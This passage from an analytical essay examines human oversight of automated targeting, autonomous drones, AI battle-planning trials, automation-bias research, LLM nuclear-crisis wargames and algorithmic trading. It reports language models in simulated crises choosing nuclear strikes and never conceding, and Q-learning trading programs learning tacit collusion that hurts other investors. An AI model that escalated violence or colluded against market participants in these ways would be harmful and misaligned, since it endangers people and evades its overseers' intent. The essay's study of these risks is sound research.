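According to the officers, a check of several hundred names early in the war found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and the military then let staff use its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly confirming that it belonged to a man, and handled dozens a day. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of the people listed were not militants, and checking that each target was a man would have removed very few of them.

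At 20 seconds each, 60 names a day take only 20 minutes. The officer surely had other work, but by his own figures he could have spent two minutes on each name and finished in two hours, so the 20-second checks don't necessarily show a person struggling to keep up with a machine.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack was lawful. This reply doesn't directly contradict everything in the officers' account, because they were describing what people did under pressure, while the military was largely describing what its rules required. The two sides do disagree about whether Lavender marked people as militants, though the answer depends partly on whether a score from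 1 to 100 counts as identifying someone.

The six officers had used the systems, unlike most outside critics and military spokespeople. They may not have been typical, since an officer who was content with the process had less reason to talk to +972. The military has an interest in denying unlawful conduct. Its computer logs might show whether reviews took 20 seconds, if they record when analysts opened and approved each file, but nobody outside the military has published such records.

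The officers also described delays that make reaction speed an unlikely explanation. Another program alerted staff when a listed man entered his home. Hours could pass before an aircraft bombed the house, and sometimes nobody checked whether he was still inside. Officers had time to check again in such cases, and failing to do so could mean killing a family while the target was elsewhere.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

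The radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot is most likely to fail near the target, where the drone flies low and enemy jammers are close. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a jammer 500 metres from the drone produces a signal there 400 times as strong as that of a pilot's transmitter of equal power 10 kilometres away.

In final guidance, often called "last mile" guidance, the pilot picks a target on the drone's video, software locks on to its appearance, and the drone steers towards it without further commands. A person still chooses the target, and the last 500 metres take 18 seconds at 100 km/h, so human reaction time isn't the main difficulty.

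Both sides in Ukraine also avoid jamming by flying drones connected to their pilots by a long, thin fibre-optic cable. The cable doesn't make pilots react faster, so its popularity is good evidence that the armies mostly wanted a reliable connection rather than quicker reactions. Cables add weight and can snag, though, so autonomy remains attractive for some attacks.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes Russia's move towards autonomy to electronic warfare, missing GPS signals and heavy losses. The report's main example is a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians found that it had a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but no parts for communicating with an operator. V2Us have also flown in groups, apparently using painted markings to recognise one another. CSIS concludes that Russia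 has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, and its caution is appropriate because the evidence comes from wreckage and observed flights.

Safety is another motive for making drones autonomous. Kramer (2026) notes in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that drone pilots have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot puts fewer people at risk near the front.

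Kramer investigated the 6 July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia for the New York Times. A Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. Ukrainian investigators and officers believe that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and choose its own target there, most likely propane tanks.

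Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists several pieces of evidence for autonomy. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal one wasn't transmitting radio signals. That makes a human pilot very unlikely, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a pilot either. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs, but the computers might have been there only to keep the drones on course by comparing the ground with stored images. The case that the drones chose their own targets therefore depends mostly on the code, which Ukrainian officials said listed the kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

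The officials are from Ukraine, which is at war with the drone's maker, Russia, and nobody has published the drone's code for others to test. They showed the New York Times two other drones, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal one doesn't appear in the article. Russia was probably testing drones in Zaporizhzhia that choose their own final target, but it is less certain what this drone was doing when it hit the wall. The three deaths may have come from a navigation error rather than from the drone targeting people.

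Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The CSIS report mentions earlier civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the wounded, and the evidence for those incidents may be weaker.

Ukraine has tested autonomous weapons too. Tom's Hardware reports a claim by Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defence industry figure, that ten drones killed Russian soldiers in a one-off test in which nobody had a connection to watch or stop them. He said everything such a drone sees "will be killed". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed, which seems right because the claim comes from the industry that makes these weapons. The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has confirmed more recent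 tests in Crimea, but Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them.

Human reaction time does matter when one drone has to hit another in the air. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h and an attack drone coming towards it at 185 km/h would close by 34 metres in the quarter of a second a person needs to react, and a typical long-range attack drone is only about 2.5 metres across. Approaching from behind cuts the distance to 8 metres. Pilots manage such interceptions by anticipating the drone's path, but a faster or dodging drone would make automatic steering much more valuable. According to a June 2026 post that Tom's Hardware reproduced, more than 100 companies can already use Ukrainian combat footage to train AI to hunt enemy drones.

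### Too fast or too many

Apart from such interceptions, none of these attacks required a decision within a second. The school in Minab and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia were stationary. The Russian drone had no radio link, so nobody could have called it off as it approached, even if it had taken an hour to arrive.

In Iran and Gaza, human reviewers fell behind because there were so many targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The evidence from both wars supports that warning, but more reviewers or fewer targets would have given each reviewer more time. If a specialist in civilian harm needed an hour to examine a site, Centcom's former team of ten could have examined 1,000 sites in about 13 working days, while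 the one remaining specialist would have needed 125. In Gaza, 77 officers could have spent ten minutes on each of 37,000 names in ten working days, and Israel had called up some 300,000 reservists.

Skilled reviewers are scarce, and a reservist who drives a tank can't quickly switch to analysing intercepted phone calls. But the Pentagon cut nine specialists it already had at Centcom. Officials cited by Bloomberg weren't sure that even the full team's checks would have flagged the school.

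The argument for speed is stronger for moving targets. If a missile launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, a review that takes an hour will miss it, and software that finds the launcher in seconds leaves a person more of those ten minutes to think. Some of the 13,000 targets in Iran were probably mobile, but Centcom hasn't published a breakdown. Surprise also mattered, because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That required missiles to arrive at nearly the same time, but the targets could still be approved weeks apart.

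American and Israeli leaders wanted large numbers of targets quickly in Iran and Gaza, and this explains the hurry better than competition with enemy systems does. There is no public evidence that Iran or Hamas had a targeting system that American or Israeli staff needed to outpace. In Ukraine, competition did drive automation, because each side's jamming gave the other a reason to build drones that could work without a radio link.

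According to officials cited by Bloomberg, the demand for an overwhelming first day left planners with less time for each target. If Maven reduced six hours of list-making to ten minutes, planners could have spent the remaining 5 hours and 50 minutes looking at recent pictures of the sites.

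## Trials of people and machines deciding under time pressure

The US Air Force has compared how well the same officers plan with and without software, a comparison missing from the reports from Gaza and Iran. It did this in a series of two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each one, companies write planning software in Las Vegas, and military battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, try it in simulated combat.

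### Plans in seconds

In the first experiment, in April 2025, battle managers had to work out which actions against an object were possible, permitted and desirable. They played one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reported that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software made about as many errors as people did. Henley works in public affairs for an Air Force wing involved in the experiments, so these are the organisers' own figures. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because the battle managers used the new software second.

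DASH 2, in July, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. Officials and reporters have given very different figures for how much faster the software was:

| Speed-up | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 16 times | "Recommendations", according to Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme |
| 120 times | 16 minutes for officers to write three plans, against 8 seconds for software to write ten |
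| 400 times | The same figures, as time per plan |

The times in the last two rows come from Major General Robert Claude, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated the figure of 400. Ohlund's smaller figure appears in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, where one operator estimated that the unaided process took about 10 minutes, not 16. A sixteenfold speedup would cut 16 minutes to one, which might include the time an officer needs to pick a plan, but Ohlund didn't explain his calculation.

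Claude acknowledged that some of the machine's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. Such an error is hard to spot without checking the weather, because the plan otherwise looks sensible. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software was about as accurate as people overall. One company's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single correction would have raised that above 90 per cent.

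Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 50 minutes to read one problem's solutions. The software ranked its suggestions, so the officer would read only the first few. The ranking therefore matters more than the other 290 or so options, but the published percentages don't measure how often the best plan came first.

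### The best tool against the average officer

In the DASH 3 trial in September 2025, officers from the United States, Canada and Britain and software tools wrote full courses of action for problems such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their options were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were workable.

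The comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. The Air Force did the judging, and neither Henley nor Ohlund says how many plans the judges scored or whether they knew which ones came from software. Ohlund gave other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the officers under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everybody received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the best software retained but people forgot under pressure. The winning company had also reworked all of this material into a form its program could process.

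The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually. The software had trouble with weather in DASH 2, so the 97 per cent may partly reflect an easier test.

Even so, a gap this large leaves plenty of time for checking. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always reveals whether a plan would work, and a crew that finds a fault starts again. Officers took 19 minutes per plan and 48 per cent of their plans were workable, so they would need 50 minutes on average to get a sound one. With the best tool, they would need just over six. Skipping the check would save only five more minutes, compared with the 44 that the software already saves.

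Writing courses of action is also just one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, doing one instantly would shorten the whole process by 8 per cent. The Air Force therefore linked three tools in May 2026, each handling a different function. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time. That five- or sixfold gain is much smaller than 120 or 400, and it is one officer's impression of a team that had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was still going on.

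Linking tools can also multiply their errors. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time.

The next experiment, in July 2026, gave crews ambiguous problems and changed the rules of engagement while they worked. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund said that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". The article gives no figures for speed or quality. Problems without a perfect answer test judgement better, but they are harder to score.

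None of the DASH tools fires anything, but Ohlund speaks of moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he explains that "on the loop" means the computer prepares and ranks all the recommendations and a person makes the final decision. A person who makes the final decision is still "in the loop" by the usual definition.

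### Software in the cockpit

Close air combat requires very fast decisions. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position and motion, which a real aircraft's sensors can't do. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision, so the pilot had little practice against them. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* repeats Scharre's observation that AI pilots in simulations can make manoeuvres no human could withstand. That may matter in a real aircraft with nobody on board, but it doesn't explain the 5–0 result, because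 the human pilot was in a simulator and felt no acceleration.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. Safety pilots on board could take over, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. A safety pilot can't notice and correct a subtle mistake in a second, so safety depended heavily on limits in the software and on starting with easier manoeuvres.

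DARPA didn't publish who won. The flights are good evidence that software can fly a real fighter in close combat within safety rules, but they don't confirm the 5–0 result.

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested AI for longer-range air combat on a Gripen E fighter. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, and on the third flight it flew against a real Gripen. Late that year, uncrewed jets built in Turkey and Australia shot down target drones with missiles, though neither test pitted software against a pilot.

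A pilot also has to decide whether to use the software. The War Zone reports that in earlier DARPA tests, at least one pilot switched off his AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### What people do with a machine's advice

In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this kind of judgement on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

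People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Participants also responded to the task's difficulty and to how competent the adviser was supposed to be. They were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the size of the effect may differ in a crew. But the pattern is worrying for armed forces that introduce software quickly, because officers who learn only a little about it in a short course could trust it too much.

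Henley treats rising trust during DASH 3 as a success. One lieutenant told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her own trust. Whether that trust was justified depends on how reliably the lieutenant could find the other 20 per cent. The organisers could measure this by mixing faulty plans with good ones and counting how many of the faulty ones the officers approved. Paul Lushenko has more recently surveyed American officers about hypothetical AI weapons, but a survey of attitudes doesn't measure how often someone would approve a bad recommendation.

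The best experiments on professionals are old and come from aviation. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots in a simulator that falsely reported an engine fire. Every pilot who received the message shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. The crew of the Vincennes similarly misremembered an airliner as descending, but in the simulator the false report came from a machine.

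Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a related experiment with students in 1999. Students who watched the gauges without help noticed about 97 per cent of important events. Others had a computer that usually alerted them, and they noticed only about 59 per cent of the events it missed.

If a computer catches 95 of 100 events, a person who stayed as alert as before would catch nearly all of the other five, and the pair would miss about one event in 700. If the person catches only 59 per cent of the events the computer misses, the pair misses about one in 50, which is only slightly better than the person alone. A military that counted its human supervisor as a fully independent check would underestimate its misses by a factor of about 14.

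### How long it takes to regain control

Researchers on automated driving have measured how quickly a supervisor can step in. Typically, a driver in a simulator reads or watches a film while the car drives itself. The car then signals the driver to take over, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake.

Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in 2019. Drivers took over in 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. In a 2017 study of 26 people by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency.

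A driver can hold the wheel without understanding the traffic. In 2017, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed people short videos of a road and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants needed 7 to 12 seconds to place the other cars correctly, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. In a 2014 simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Christian Gold and colleagues found in 2013 that drivers with less warning decided sooner but generally drove worse afterwards.

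Knight Capital lost an average of about $460,000 every 2.7 seconds, or about $6.8 million every 40 seconds. A Phalanx gun fires about 200 rounds in 2.7 seconds.

People supervising most weapons and trading systems would probably need longer than these times, mainly because the cars in the experiments alerted their drivers when they needed help. Knight's faulty server sent nothing that staff recognised as an alarm, and the Patriot software that mistook a Tornado for a missile gave its crew no warning that it might be wrong. When a machine fails without a clear warning, the supervisor also needs time to notice. A driver can look through the windscreen, while a missile crew often has only a screen that shows the same system's conclusions.

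In other ways, military and trading supervisors have an easier task than the drivers. Crews can train for the handover, whereas most drivers in these studies had little practice. A trading supervisor can use a kill switch instead of taking over. This may leave the firm with unwanted shares, but it stops new trades from adding to the losses. Stopping a ship's defences is more dangerous, because a missile may hit the ship seconds later.

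### Where a supervisor can help

The table gives approximate limits on what a person on the loop can do in the time available. These limits assume that the machine raises an alarm. If it failed silently, the person would need more time at every level.

| Time between alarm and harm | What the supervisor can do | Is this an effective check? |
|---|---|---|
| Under a quarter of a second | Nothing | No |
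| A quarter of a second to 3 seconds | Press a stop button without knowing the cause | Only if stopping is safe and the alarm is nearly always right |
| 3 to 30 seconds | Take over a familiar task, or check one reading | Sometimes, for a trained person who knows what to check |
| 30 seconds to 10 minutes | Compare a second source, or ask someone elsewhere | Often, if that source is available and independent |
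| More than 10 minutes | Investigate, consult and reject the proposal | Yes, if the number of cases leaves enough time for each |

Trading races fall in the first row. A ship facing a fast missile, with 5.5 seconds to decide in the earlier example, is near the low end of the third row. The officers in DASH had enough time for the last row. In the first two rows, a supervisor may still help after the initial harm by stopping later orders or a second missile.

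Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the request came with a sound or vibration and when they had practised, and later when they were holding a phone or tablet. More warnings aren't necessarily better. Before the mistaken Citigroup order of 2022, the trader got 711 warning messages in a pop-up window that showed only the first 18 lines, and he could dismiss them all without scrolling down.

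Asking people to think before they see the machine's answer also reduces blind trust. In a 2021 experiment with meal choices, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants decide first, or wait for the AI's suggestion. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately received a suggestion with an explanation. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction might choose a less effective one. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer errors when they expected to have to justify their accuracy, which suggests that armies should record and question approvals as well as refusals.

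After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy paid for a research programme on decisions under stress. Its researchers built a display that showed an aircraft's recent movements together with the evidence for and against its being hostile. Experienced officers who used it in simulations asked fewer clarifying questions and took more of the necessary actions on time. The display left the decisions to the officers, but it would have shown the captain of the Vincennes at a glance that the airliner was climbing.

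When people can't respond in time, designers can give the machine a safe action to take by itself. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping ordinarily give a driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts to stop itself. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried software that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. It works because pilots almost never want to fly into the ground, so the software doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. A ship's defence system, however, has to distinguish a missile from an airliner, and both firing and holding fire can kill people.

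## Simulated crises and simulated markets

The experiments with battle managers, pilots and drivers mostly paired one person with one system. A flash war would involve at least two automated systems, and no government can safely test one with real weapons, so researchers simulate it in wargames. Economists build artificial markets in which programs trade with one another. The results of both depend heavily on the rules the designers choose.

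### A crisis at machine speed

The wargame closest to a flash war appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Wong and eight colleagues. In their scenario, China is the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous systems. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could make a conflict escalate just as fast.

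Players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and they used these settings to show resolve. A commander who switches a missile battery to automatic tells the other side that an attack will bring an immediate response. But the switch also removes the time in which someone might notice a misunderstanding. RAND reports that the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. The team had speculated that machines might destroy only each other and hardly anyone would care, but the simulated fighting killed people, and Wong said the game was different after that.

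One game can show that such an escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is or how much speed contributed to it. The four countries were already in a tense confrontation, and slower weapons might have led to war too. A tabletop game also contains no real autonomous weapons, so someone has to decide how the imaginary ones behave. In another experiment that year, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) at RAND did this openly. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* describes how they rewrote the rules and combat statistics of a commercial wargame to represent autonomous vehicles. The vehicles' performance in combat depended partly on numbers the researchers had chosen.

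To measure the effect of speed, a team would have to play the same crisis many times with fast and slow machines. If unintended escalation occurred in 30 per cent of slow games and 60 per cent of fast ones, the team would need about 40 games of each kind to detect the difference reliably. Few generals have time to play 80 wargames, but researchers can run that many with language models as the players.

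### Language models as national leaders

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early version in 2024. They put language models in charge of eight invented countries and told them their actions would have real consequences. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes some games that opened peacefully and others that opened with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. The models are now obsolete, and the games didn't test speed, because every country moved once per simulated day however long its model took to answer.

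The newer games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) have had the most attention. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other's next move and announced an intention. Each then chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and didn't have to do what it had announced. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

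In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 16, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
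|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The first three rows give the share of each model's appearances, and they help to explain why nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games (20 out of 21). On average, a model used them in 76 per cent of its appearances. If two such models play and decide independently, at least one will use nuclear weapons in 94 per cent of games. Longer games also raise the figure. A critical LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, calculates that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions. At that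 rate, a model would use nuclear weapons at least once in 84 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games.

The post's main complaint is about Payne's rule for accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being replaced by one that was one to three steps more severe. These accidents occurred 46 times and caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, both times after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Payne reports this too, but still counts both wars in GPT-5.2's 14 per cent.

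### Deadlines and speed

Payne's most relevant result on speed is the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before the deadline, which an accident turned into all-out war.

A deadline in these games was a number of turns, so the result doesn't show that faster decisions are more dangerous. The models could deliberate at length and wrote about 1,200 words of reasoning per decision. The deadlines instead made waiting riskier. As in Schelling's argument about surprise attack, a side that expects to lose if it does nothing has more reason to strike. The deadline scenarios also had different stories from the others, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

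Language models deliberate much faster than a cabinet, at least when measured in words. Payne compares his games with the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy's advisers produced about 260,000 recorded words in 43 hours of meetings. A model writing 100 words a second would produce as many in 43 minutes. But Kennedy's committee spent some of its time waiting for new photographs and replies from Moscow, and faster deliberation would not have made those arrive sooner.

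Most other wargames with AI also vary who decides or what the players know. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI at George Mason University, fifteen NATO attachés and senior officers played against a Russian side run by ChatGPT. For *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS ran games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security, and randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. Neither study compares a fast machine with a slow one, so both provide only indirect evidence about the speed claim.

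### Why the models escalate

Payne's scoring gives a model good reason to escalate. Each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity. Nuclear strikes wear down both sides' forces, but a leader who builds a large enough lead in territory wins the game, however many people die. Every game produced a winner, including those that reached strategic nuclear war.

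*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers a different explanation. Models learn from published texts, and the classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public statements will get a distorted picture. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide data on the models but little evidence of how people would behave in a crisis.

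Dustin League and William Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that AI players escalate because of the game's design rather than the models' training. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they let AI players set their own goals in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The players found a way to end the crisis, and did so again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson don't claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version just a few times and their players could write any move they liked instead of choosing from Payne's list.

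Payne's results suggest that both explanations are partly right. GPT-5.2 had the same training in every game but behaved very differently when it faced a deadline, so training alone can't explain its behavior. The rules alone can't explain the results either, because in one alliance scenario Claude and Gemini quickly escalated to a strategic threat, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

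*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with no opponent and no score. It gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models had five options: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear weapons, or use nuclear weapons. Depending on the model, they picked one of the two nuclear options between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for random choice. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

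If that 1.9 per cent applied independently to each player on every turn of a 16-turn, two-player game, at least one player would use nuclear weapons in about 46 per cent of games. This is less than half of Payne's rate, even though the 1.9 per cent comes from the most extreme of the eight models. The comparison is rough because the models and situations differ, but it suggests that the number of turns alone doesn't explain Payne's result. Having an opponent and being rewarded for escalation probably explain much of the rest.

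The answers also depended on details that shouldn't matter much. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. A general who asked such a model for advice only once couldn't tell whether asking again would produce a different answer.

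### Models and human experts

Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and asked older GPT models to simulate the same teams. The models' answers overlapped considerably with the experts'. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive and that their answers change with the scenario. Jensen and colleagues' description fits the overlap better.

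The simulated teams varied too little. Telling the model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. Human teams include people who disagree, like the officer on the Vincennes who suggested the aircraft might be an airliner. An army that replaced ten staff officers with ten copies of a model might lose that dissent without noticing.

League and Dawson found an even more obvious lack of variety. In their games about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history rather than responding to the situation, which could be dangerous in a crisis that only superficially resembles a past one.

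### A run on a fund

Automated systems can also cause trouble together in markets. In *Ex Machina* (2026), the European Central Bank economists Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik, Agnese Leonello and Ettore Panetti simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Withdrawals work like a bank run because the fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay those who leave, and those who stay bear the loss.

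Suppose 100 investors each have £100 in a fund. Anyone who leaves today gets £100, but the fund has to sell £125 of assets to pay it. Whatever is left then grows by 5 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

| Investors who leave | What each remaining investor gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | £105 |
| 10 | £102 |
| 16 | £100 |
| 20 | £98 |
| 50 | £79 |

Staying is better if fewer than 16 investors leave, and leaving is better if more do. The fund's assets are equally good in every row, so a sensible investor mainly has to guess what the others will do.

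The economists tried two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each possible action, updates it after seeing the result, and usually picks the action with the highest score. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, these programs tended to either all stay in the fund or all leave, and leaned towards leaving even when the fund was sound.

The example shows how that could happen. Untrained programs begin by choosing at random, so about half leave. Those that stay get £79 and those that leave get £100, so all the programs soon learn to leave. The fund can then pay only £80 each on average. The programs don't learn that everyone could have had £105, because nearly all of them would have to stay at once to find out.

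The second kind of investor was a language model, which reasoned about the fund and the other investors. These models avoided unnecessary panics, but they formed different beliefs about one another, so some withdrew and others stayed. A split like this isn't always safer. In the example, the fund copes easily if 10 investors leave at random, but if 30 do, those who stay get only £94.

Both results depend on how the programs form their expectations. A firm could train its Q-learning program on calmer simulations, and customers who all use the same app with the same instructions might disagree less than the language models did. The experiment also doesn't test reaction time. Funds of this kind usually pay out once a day, so people have plenty of time to intervene if they know what to do.

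### Programs that learn to collude

Coordination between trading programs can also profit their owners. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which a few Q-learning programs had some information about a share's true value. The programs learned to limit their trading and share the profits as a cartel would, without communicating or being instructed to collude.

For example, suppose two programs know that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 1 cent. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by 8 cents, and each makes $160. If they collude and each buys 3,000, the price rises by 6 cents and each makes $180. Either could make $202.50 by cheating once and buying 4,500, but if the other then went back to competing, the cheater would make $20 less in every later round. Collusion hurts other investors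 by making the price less accurate, since it moves only half of the way to the true value instead of two thirds.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that this could happen in two ways. When prices were clear enough to reveal cheating, the programs learned to punish it. When prices were too noisy for that, the programs sometimes stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses and never tried it often enough to learn that it was profitable. The second way is hard to prosecute, since the programs had no agreement and no threat to enforce one. It also resembles the run on the fund, where early bad results taught the programs to avoid an option that would have been good.

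Dou and Goldstein's newer research is about manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. In the basic strategy, which is old, speculators buy a share worth £10 until it costs £10.20, positive-feedback investors push it to £10.50, and the speculators sell to them before the price drops back. This works only while those investors keep following the trend, so a simulation in which they never learn from their losses would exaggerate the danger.

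Speed helps Q-learning programs learn to collude, but they don't have to react within microseconds. They need many rounds of practice, which they get sooner if they interact thousands of times a day rather than once a week.

### Changing a trader's reaction time

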